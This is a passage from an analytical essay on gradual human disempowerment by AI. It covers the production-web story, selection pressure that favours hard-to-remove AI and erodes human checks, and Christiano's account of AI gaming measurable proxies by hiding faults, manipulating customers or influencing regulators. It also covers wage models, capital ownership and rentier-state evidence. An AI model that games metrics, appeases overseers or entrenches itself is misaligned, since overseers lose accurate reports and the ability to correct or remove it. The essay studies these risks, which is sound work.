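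Critch and Russell draw a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way nobody had planned and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can cause harm for which no single company is responsible, but people were able to step in and reverse it. For harm that is harder to undo, they point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate because oil companies interfere with the rules. The comparison is only partial, since oil companies have human owners who profit from the interference, while the companies in the production web eventually benefit hardly anyone.

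Critch published an earlier version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which people or machines take part in it, and his main example is competitive pressure to produce. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that a company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could also be fully automated, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as the others. The reader asked at what point such a company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests.

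Competition is only part of the answer, because the story assumes that the software learned its aims by imitating business leaders and so pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. It also assumes that the companies' boards can't tell whether the software is serving people or merely appeasing them. Without those assumptions, shareholders would keep some control, though people who own no shares would still have lost the influence they had as workers.

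### Selection without a decision

The explanations so far involve managers who weigh costs and benefits. In Hendrycks's account, control can pass to AI systems even if no manager changes their mind. He applies natural selection, which can occur outside biology wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies use different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers buy more of some than of others.

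Suppose that 100 firms of equal size share a market. Fifty keep people in charge and don't grow, while the other fifty delegate decisions to machines and grow by 10% a year. After ten years, the firms that delegate do 72% of the business, and after twenty years 87%. No firm has changed its policy, but people are in charge of a much smaller share of the business than at the start.

Hendrycks also explains how human oversight might disappear within a single firm. At first, people check the system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. It then gives the system vaguer tasks, such as planning a new advertising campaign based on earlier successes. Eventually it gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a related result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that effective human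 oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI gets more reliable. This makes sense because if a system makes one mistake in ten thousand decisions, an inspector who approves everything without looking will almost always be right. A firm would have this problem even if it had no competitors.

Selection could also favour AI systems because people depend on them. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and one so closely tied into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. People are more likely to get rid of the first. After many such choices, the systems still in use will tend to be hard to remove, even if nobody designed them that way. In Kaczynski's argument, by contrast, dependence is only a side effect of delegating to machines that decide well.

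The argument is weakest where it assumes that selection favours the traits Hendrycks fears. Customers, insurers and courts also affect which products succeed, and they can punish a company whose software breaks the law. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps a system spread, but worries that merely seeming useful helps too. He also expects a system told, in effect, "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one that never breaks it, because it has more options. That holds only if the authorities catch offenders too rarely, or punish them too lightly, to cancel the advantage.

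Hendrycks describes how developers moved from programs with rules that people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that perform better but are much harder to understand. This history shows competition affecting how people build AI, which was also Joy's point. But it is also limited, because it gives less evidence about how much authority companies give AI once they have it. Hendrycks doesn't regard the outcome as fixed, since he thinks economic and international coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition.

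### Better by what measure?

Christiano raises a more basic objection, that people who delegate for better results may not get them. In *What Failure Looks Like*, he distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error won't solve the problem of helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

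Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage, and Christiano expects machine learning to increase it, because machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score best. At first, the scores and the real goals improve together, as when a company earns more profit by making better products. Later, the system finds strategies that raise the score without serving the goal, such as manipulating customers or influencing regulators. People can correct the measure for a time, but as the strategies get more complicated, people need machines for that too, and those machines also work towards something measurable.

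The power company from the earlier example counts power cuts. Its software might reduce the count by repairing weak lines, or by making faults harder for customers to report. If the managers see only the count, either method will look like better decision-making and give them the same reason to hand over the next task. Kaczynski's premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that machines bring better *measured* results. This claim is easier to believe, but it makes the argument more worrying, because people could give up control without getting good decisions in return.

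Competition makes the problem worse if investors and customers rely on the same measures. A company that reports every fault will look less reliable than a rival that hides some. Christiano expects countries to face similar pressure, since those that try to slow down would quickly fall behind.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that such a halfway state wouldn't last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to make better-aligned ones and to reverse most of the harm, such as manipulation by social networks that maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse the harm, they would eventually lose nearly everything. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

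Shulman's objection is persuasive for harms that people can recognise and that one company or government can fix. But he expected people to reverse the harms "collectively", and the two-firm game shows why that can fail even when everyone understands the problem. For example, a social network that stops maximising clicks might lose users to one that continues.

### What firms and users were doing in 2025 and 2026

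From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms were more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

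The trend is harder to establish. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculated that the adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. But the Federal Reserve (2026) points out that in November the Census Bureau broadened its question from whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. Some of the apparent rise after that date may therefore come from the new wording.

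These surveys measure whether firms use AI, not whether they let it make decisions, so a firm that uses AI to draft advertisements counts the same as one that lets it set prices. They also provide some evidence against very strong competitive pressure so far, since around four in five firms were still in business in early 2026 without using AI. Pressure could still be building in particular industries, or among the large firms that adopted AI first.

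Usage data from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, come closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic separates automation, in which a user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on the task together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, compared with about half on its chat website. This gap is to be expected, because the interface lets a company connect Claude to its own software, often so that nobody has to type.

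On the website, the balance hardly changed over the following months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports 52% joint work and 45% automation for November 2025. By February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, joint work had reached 53%. Anthropic's March 2026 report also found slightly more joint work through the programming interface. Automation there fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how Anthropic classified the work, so it may not mean that businesses took decisions back.

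Anthropic's June 2026 report rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks on its own, than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. A typical user writing a blog post went through 13 rounds of discussion with Claude in chat or Cowork, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

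When Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, people still delegated more in Claude Code, by 0.26 points, so a better model does not fully explain the difference. The product's design may encourage delegation, or people who want to delegate may choose that product. Neither reason appears in Kaczynski's passage or involves competition between firms.

The June report also contains some evidence that people are not simply drifting towards handing everything over. Compared with work typical of low-paid occupations, Claude produced more text per turn in work typical of better-paid ones, but users also stayed more involved, with about one and a half times as many turns. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security and felt that their skills were becoming more valuable. One would expect the opposite if they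 were about to stop investing in those skills. But the respondents were frequent Claude users who chose to answer, and 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers.

Most of these tasks are also far from the decisions that keep a society running. Someone who delegates a blog post can still write the next one without help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists accumulated delegation as a possible route to permanent disempowerment, but only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence or temporary delegation alone does not meet that standard.

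Some business uses are more consequential. PPC Land lists automated trading among the uses in which people are largely absent from individual interactions, but its examples are monitoring positions, proposing investments and informing traders, so a person may still decide whether to invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents.

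Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also quote Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Dorsey said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year. This sounds more like Kaczynski's explanation than like competition, since Dorsey gives Block's own needs as the reason and expects others to follow. But a chief executive who announces job cuts has an interest in making them sound forward-looking. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest specifically in AI automation. Such firms may be motivated by a wish for fewer disputes with their workers.

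The evidence up to 2026 therefore shows adoption and some delegation, but not that competition forced either. To show that, researchers would need to know whether firms that delegate earn more and take customers from firms that don't. Adoption rates and counts of conversations don't measure this, so it is unclear whether a firm that delegates alone would earn 14 or 9. A comparison with organisations that have no competitors, such as tax offices and water utilities, would also help. If they delegated as quickly as shops and banks, better results or lower costs would probably be enough to explain the delegation.

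## What happens to people's income when machines do the work?

A company that hands work to machines stops paying the people who used to do it. Kaczynski hardly considers this loss of income. In the elite case he calls the masses "superfluous" but doesn't explain how they would lose their livelihood. Even if machines did everything better, ordinary people could in principle go on growing food and building houses for one another, which would leave them poor compared with the elite but no poorer than before the machines arrived.

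Joy quotes a passage from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* in which robot industries compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and drive their prices beyond what people can pay. People who can't afford the necessities of life are then "squeezed out of existence". Moravec compares them to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years of meeting slightly more efficient mammals from the north.

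Suppose a farmer rents a field for $10,000 a year and lives on what he grows there. A robot company then offers the landlord $100,000 a year to cover the same field with solar panels. The farmer works as well as ever, but he loses the field. If he owned it, he could rent it to the company and live on that income. Moravec's argument therefore applies mainly to people who have to buy or rent what they need.

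Moravec was describing a completely free market, and he pointed out that nobody lives in one. He thought governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on the products of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. Joy called the passage a textbook dystopia and moved on to Moravec's view that robots would eventually succeed humanity. Joy didn't develop Moravec's points about prices or taxes.

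### Hanson's model

At about the same time, the economist Robin Hanson used standard growth theory to work out how intelligent machines would affect wages. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he noted that economists had recognised the problem since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machines that replace workers.

In Hanson's model, either a person or a computer can do each job. Computers first take over the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. This affects wages in two opposite ways. Jobs depend on each other, so an architect becomes more valuable when computers do the calculations quickly and cheaply. But people whose jobs go to computers have to compete for the jobs that remain. While computers do few jobs, the first effect is stronger and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, the second can become stronger, and wages then fall about as fast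 as computer prices, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years.

He gives an example in which computers go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to doing three quarters in only four years. Output per person more than doubles, growing by 22% a year, but his equations imply that wages fall by a quarter. Wages fall because computers become four times cheaper, while people move to jobs where their advantage over computers is only three times as large.

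Hanson allowed for two exceptions. The first is services that customers may want only from a person, for example because being served by a human carries status. If these services keep a constant share of the economy, wages can keep rising with it. The second is income from property. Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, restates Hanson's view as saying that wages fall to subsistence level for people and machines alike, but people consume far more than that because they own more than their labour.

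Hanson's paper came out a year after Joy's essay, but it relied on economics older than 2000. The most alarming part of the mechanism, rising prices for the things people need to live, was already in the passage Joy quoted.

### A falling ceiling on wages

If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $40, an employer who can buy the machine has no reason to pay a person more than $40 an hour for the same work. The machine's price therefore caps the wage for that job. If that price halves every two years, the cap falls to $5 an hour after six years.

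| Years from now | Ceiling if machines are as fast as people | Ceiling if machines take three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $120 |
| 2 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $10 | $30 |
| 6 | $5 | $15 |

Someone who earns $25 an hour would face no pressure to take a pay cut for about 16 months, because the ceiling would still be above their wage. They might get a rise, if machines elsewhere in the company made their work more valuable. After that, they could keep the job only by accepting a wage that halved every two years. A minimum wage wouldn't save the job, since an employer who had to pay a person more than the machine costs would buy the machine.

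Switching to work that machines do three times more slowly delays the fall in wages by about three years but doesn't prevent it. The ceiling on wages disappears only for tasks that no machine can do, or that customers want a person to do. The price of the machine could also stop falling, perhaps because electricity became scarce. That would protect wages, but the worker would then pay more for electricity, which was Moravec's worry.

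### Why wages could collapse before machines can do everything

Wages for tasks that only people can do have no such ceiling, but they can still fall if too many people need the work. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. The economy needs all the tasks in combination, so those that still require people become bottlenecks and pay well.

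Pay for the tasks left to people depends on how many machines have been built. If machines can do most tasks but few have been built, displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks. Eventually an extra worker in those tasks adds no more to output than an extra machine would in the automated ones, and people earn only what a machine earns. If investors build more machines, the automated tasks produce more, human work becomes relatively scarce again, and wages recover.

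Korinek and Suh chose starting values that give workers about two thirds of all income. With those values, and with output and wages starting at 100, their equations give these results.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Stock of machines | Output | Wages | Share of income paid for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Unchanged | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | Unchanged | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 82% | Unchanged | 131 | 36 | 18% |
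| 82% | Doubled | 222 | 104 | 31% |
| 100% | Doubled | 239 | 36 | 10% |

If machines can do 82% of tasks but their number hasn't grown, wages fall by almost two thirds, even though people are still needed for the rest. If the number of machines has doubled, wages are slightly higher than at the start. But once machines can do every task, wages drop to 36 however many machines there are, because no tasks are left that only people can do.

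Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years end. If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. On the fourth path, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year.

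The production model also includes land and minerals, which nobody can produce more of. This holds back growth and worsens the outlook for wages. The result resembles Moravec's prediction, but the model doesn't require robots that bid against people on their own behalf. Enough "nostalgic jobs" could help. These are jobs, such as those of priests and judges, that society reserves for people even when machines could do them.

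The paths are assumptions about how fast automation proceeds, so the model can't predict which one the world is on. It also has a single representative household that owns all the machines, and when wages collapse, that household lives on its other income. The model therefore shows how work could lose its value, but not how many people would become poor.

### Growing richer and losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues use a graph inspired by these simulations, but they are interested in influence as well as income. They start from the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Both figures reflect the implicit alignment in their coffee example. People steer the economy by earning and spending wages, usually without meaning to.

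In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, income from shares or government payments might keep people well off while their part of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households spend 70. Over some decades, output rises to 1,000 and household spending to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their spending now directs 14% of the economy, down from 70%. The rest might go into huge computing centres that do calculations nobody understands, for purposes that don't matter to people. The economy would still be thriving by the usual measures, such as GDP.

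A fall in consumers' share of total spending doesn't prove that people are losing influence. In any investment boom, companies spend more on factories and consumers account for a smaller share of the total, but the companies still expect to sell to people eventually. People lose influence only if the investment never serves them, or if they no longer decide what to invest in.

Absolute disempowerment, the loss of even basic necessities, could happen as Moravec described if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A household that spends 40 of its income of 100 on food, housing and heating would need 240 if those prices rose sixfold, so it could not afford them even if its income doubled to 200. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on because other customers pay better. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual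 worlds, could still be abundant, because thinking would be cheap even if land was expensive.

Government payments could prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as governments were willing to make them, which depends on what a state still needs from its citizens. They would do less for people's bargaining power. For this reason, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers who have several offers can demand better conditions. In Korinek and Suh's model, such jobs could help for as long as society kept them for people. Workers' bargaining power would still be weaker than it is now, because a government that pays people for work it could automate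 can also stop paying them.

### Would people who own the machines keep their influence?

Hanson, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects that people could live on capital after wages have fallen. Many go further and argue that humans would stay in charge because they own everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a version of this argument from the blog *No Set Gauge*. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, so each person's share of the total never changes.

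In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the richest would pull ahead of everyone else. In the past, the accumulation of capital was partly self-correcting. A workshop with more hammers than hands gets little use from another hammer, so as the rich invested more, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Robots that can hold the hammers would remove this limit, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%.

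According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households that do have wealth hold much of it in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building robots or running computers. They measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The US figure is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest they found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With full automation, they suggest it might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved equally and earned the same returns. In practice the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, so the gap could keep growing.

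They propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because robot factories can move almost anywhere. Without it, only a few families would keep their influence through ownership. This is the elite case, with ownership of capital as the source of the elite's power.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that even the owners of capital would lose their influence. His example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The new factories and railways needed capital, so the aristocracy should have been in a perfect position to stay on top. But within one or two centuries it became a minor force at best, even in countries where nobody took its land by violence.

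Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and much of the profit went to newcomers whom landowners didn't know how to judge or couldn't invest in. He expects the same with AI. If independent AI agents keep even 1% of the new wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share eventually dwindles, though at that rate it takes 69 rounds to halve. But Millidge thinks established owners have historically kept less than half of the gains. If they keep half, they own 3% of the economy after five rounds. If the economy also triples in each round, they are more than seven times as rich by then, so they may not feel poor.

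Readers of Millidge's essay disputed its account of history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answered that this counts only the families that survived. Both may be right, since a family can keep its fortune and lose its power, which is what he predicts for humanity.

A more damaging objection is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who worked for themselves. One reader imagined an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, who worked only to make the aristocrats richer. Those aristocrats would not have lost ground, and AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would be like those workers. Trammell and Patel make a similar assumption when they write that new fortunes will stop displacing old ones once entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned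 and passed down". Millidge's leak requires AI systems that keep some of what they earn, and he admits that companies have little direct incentive to build them. He expects them to come from mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

One of his arguments doesn't depend on AI systems owning anything. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and they rarely intervene except to prevent a disaster. If the managers were AI systems that worked faster and understood more than any shareholder, people could legally own the whole economy and decide very little. Their control would depend on how well they could check what the systems did.

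Both sides also assume that property rights survive. Another of Millidge's readers asked why very powerful AI systems would respect those rights if they didn't like the results. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected more broadly that economic arguments about AI often rest on key assumptions that are unstated and sometimes absurd.

### Pay, hiring and productivity in 2026

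In the third quarter of 2026, the American labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because the two come from different statistical series. Small quarterly changes also mean little, because the estimates are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1%, as Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported, and had lowered it to 53.7% by the summer.

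Workers' share of US GDP has long been declining, but most of the decline happened before companies had useful AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker trade unions and manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

Productivity in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Workers were therefore getting a smaller share of a growing total, though their pay was still rising. That fits Korinek and Suh's path with 20 years to full automation, on which wages rise at first. It fits their slow-automation path equally well, because there too wages grow while the labour share declines a little. The two paths look much alike in their early years, so these figures can't be used to distinguish them.

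The hiring figures are more suggestive. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The researchers found that companies were mostly holding back on hiring rather than dismissing people. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the economy it had barely changed.

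The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Something other than chatbots must therefore have started the decline, which supports the researchers' caution. Output in those industries kept growing as employment shrank, as would be expected if software were doing more of the work, but also if companies had overhired in 2021 and could manage with fewer people.

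In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse when the remaining work can't absorb the people who lose their jobs, so the jobs added elsewhere matter as much to their argument as the jobs lost. Between April 2023 and November 2026, the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs, more than six times the number that white-collar employers cut.

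## Why do governments serve their citizens, and would they continue to?

If wages collapsed, people without property would need their governments to support them. The texts from around 2000 hardly discuss why a government would do so. In the passage Joy quoted, Moravec assumes that governments would tax the robot industries and spend the money on people. He also expects people to keep those industries cooperative by passing laws that require them to be "nice". The passage does not explain why lawmakers would continue to act in people's interests once robots produced everything.

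Kaczynski came closer to addressing the problem. In his scenario where an elite controls the machines, rulers no longer need the masses to work, which implies that they once did. But he doesn't explain how being needed had protected people, or what rulers had to give them in return for their work.

Joy's remedy, relinquishment, also depends on governments. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he explained by self-interest. The weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them. This explains a state's restraint towards its enemies but not its care for its own citizens. That gap matters because Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and freedom, and he doesn't discuss what would stop a government from using such powers against its citizens.

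Political scientists already had a possible answer. Since 1970, scholars of the Middle East had described rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. They argued that such states have less reason to listen to their citizens. Joy's essay doesn't mention this work, but the recent literature relies on it heavily.

### What a state needs from its citizens

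States have always needed people to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey most laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made governments more responsive. A state that wanted motivated soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even authoritarian governments invested in education for this reason, as in South Korea and Taiwan, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

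Kilty replied to the elite case that politicians get their power from voters, which seems to make citizens' work and taxes irrelevant. But an election removes a president only if other people act on the result. If the loser refuses to leave, officials can ignore his orders, soldiers can stop guarding him, and workers can strike. Usually nobody has to, because everyone, including the president, expects that they would. If machines did these jobs, the outcome would depend on whom the machines obeyed. Votes, though a form of explicit control, get part of their force from the state's need for people's cooperation.

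Suppose a government always raises 100 a year in taxes, partly from people and partly from AI companies that need no workers. Suppose also that people's taxes are proportional to their earnings.

| Revenue from people | Revenue from AI companies | Revenue lost if a third of people refuse to work | Revenue gained if better schools raise earnings by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
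| 10 | 90 | 3 | 1 |

A government that loses 30 has to negotiate with the strikers, while one that loses 3 can wait. If better schools cost 5 a year, the first government makes a profit of 4 on them and the last government loses 4. The last government might still pay for them because it cares about children, but it would no longer have the selfish reason to educate people that governments have today.

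The government in the last row now depends on AI companies for 90% of its money. Their owners could threaten to move abroad or withhold investment, as workers once threatened to strike. Leverage over the government would pass from many people to a few, or to nobody if the companies ran themselves.

### Soldiers and police

Kulveit and colleagues see two ways armies and police forces make a government depend on its people. A government that does too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from risks the army overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders.

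Iran's government, for example, spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979, but it still needed people to use the weapons it bought. In February 1979, after months of protests and strikes, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government fell.

With autonomous weapons, a government might need far fewer people to put down an uprising. If 200 technicians with drones could hold a capital that now takes 20,000 soldiers, the government could pay them all extremely well, house their families in safety and watch every one of them. AI would make the watching easier and could help the government identify protest organisers before anyone reached the street. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to have less crime, which is one reason people might welcome it.

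A small force has a weakness too. If one soldier in 20,000 deserts, it hardly affects the army, but one technician out of 200 might be able to ground the whole fleet. Human discretion therefore remains until machines also maintain and command the drones. But a government has to satisfy a few specialists instead of a large cross-section of the population, and the specialists' interests may be quite different from everyone else's.

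### Officials and laws

Officials and judges decide what a law means in each case. Kulveit and colleagues think this judgement keeps institutions tied to human needs. They worry that AI systems could take over drafting, interpreting and enforcing laws, which might then become too complex for people to follow without a machine's help.

Some governments have begun to delegate this work to AI. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft new laws and revise existing ones. That September, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and put it in charge of public procurement, promising that tenders would become free of corruption.

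In Porto Alegre, people delegated only the drafting of the ordinance to an AI system and still decided whether to pass it. The ordinance was short enough that any councillor could have read it before voting. The case would be more serious if the law ran to 3,000 pages and the councillors needed another AI system to find out what was in it.

Albania's reason for using AI matches one of the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues list. Governments like officials who don't take bribes, build up power of their own, or challenge them out of conviction, and software may have all three qualities. An official who can't be bribed is clearly an improvement. But an honest human official can also resign in protest or tell a journalist what the minister is doing, while software will do so only if somebody designs it to.

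Human judgement can fail as well. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded large repayments, and for years judges upheld the harsh rules. The system was only part of the scandal, because many people had the discretion to prevent the harm and didn't use it. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021, so explicit control did work, though too late for many of the families.

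AI might also make the law easier to use rather than harder. Few people can read a tax code now, and many can't afford a lawyer. Cheap, reliable legal advice from AI would help them challenge the state, as long as the state didn't control the AI.

### Competition between states

For much of modern history, rivalry between states gave rulers a reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people made better soldiers and workers. The same rivalry could work against citizens once machines do both jobs better than people can.

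Kulveit and colleagues summarise a general version of this argument by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose article *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) examines how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states. They argue that a technology that seems beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

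Suppose two rival countries each have a yearly revenue of 100. Country A spends 40 on its citizens and invests 60 in AI industries. Country B spends 10 on its citizens and invests 90. Each investment adds a tenth of its value to the country's yearly revenue from then on, and neither country's citizens produce anything. If both countries keep these proportions, this is the result after 20 years.

| | Revenue | Spent on citizens each year | Invested in AI each year |
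|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 321 | 128 | 192 |
| **Country B** | 560 | 56 | 504 |

A's citizens receive more than twice as much as B's and more than three times as much as they did at the start. Judged by how people live, A has made the better choice. But B now invests more than two and a half times as much, and if it can turn that into military power, A may feel it has to cut spending on its citizens to keep up. In the earlier game with two firms, a government could change the outcome by charging both, but no government has authority over A and B.

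The pressure depends on what happens to a state that falls behind. Weak states often survive for a long time, whereas a firm that loses its customers closes. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, helped by treaties and powerful allies. If B can't or won't attack, A can safely be smaller. The argument is therefore strongest for great powers that see each other as threats, which are also the countries most likely to develop advanced AI.

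### When everyone lives on state payments

Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could replace income lost to falling wages, but they warn that it would shift the burden onto the state. People who had lost their influence over the economy would then depend on their influence over the government, just as the government came to need them less.

Governments now depend on their citizens for revenue, and a government that angers them risks losing some of it. If a government instead taxed AI companies and paid each citizen 30,000 a year, citizens would also come to depend on it for their income. It wouldn't have to imprison protesters, because it could delay their payments on the pretext of reviewing their eligibility. Some people would probably stay at home without any threat, because they would know that the government paid their rent.

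Pensioners are a partial counterexample. In many countries, retired people live largely on state pensions, no longer work and pay less tax than they used to, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their benefits. Depending on the state doesn't make people powerless if they vote in large numbers and have a legal right to the payments. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and would be angry if their parents' benefits were cut. In a society where nobody's work was needed, people who depended on the state would have no such allies.

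### The evidence from oil states

Every state so far has needed its people's work, but some oil states have needed little tax from them. Researchers have therefore used these states to test whether governments neglect citizens whose money they don't need.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each government's democracy rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, after accounting for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's earlier level of democracy. For a country like Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP in 1995, his estimate implies a rating about 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

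Low taxes are only one possible reason. Ross also describes governments that use oil money to buy support, prevent independent groups from forming, or pay for larger security forces. Oil-based growth may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that can bargain with a ruling elite. Ross quotes one critic of the tax explanation, the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but these hadn't turned into pressure for democracy.

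Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised a bigger challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They objected that oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as history or culture, so they compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no link between reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their tests pointed to a slight benefit for democracy. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined individually, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight. The two tended to rise together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in 26. Ross had seen a sign of this problem himself, reporting in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for fixed differences between countries.

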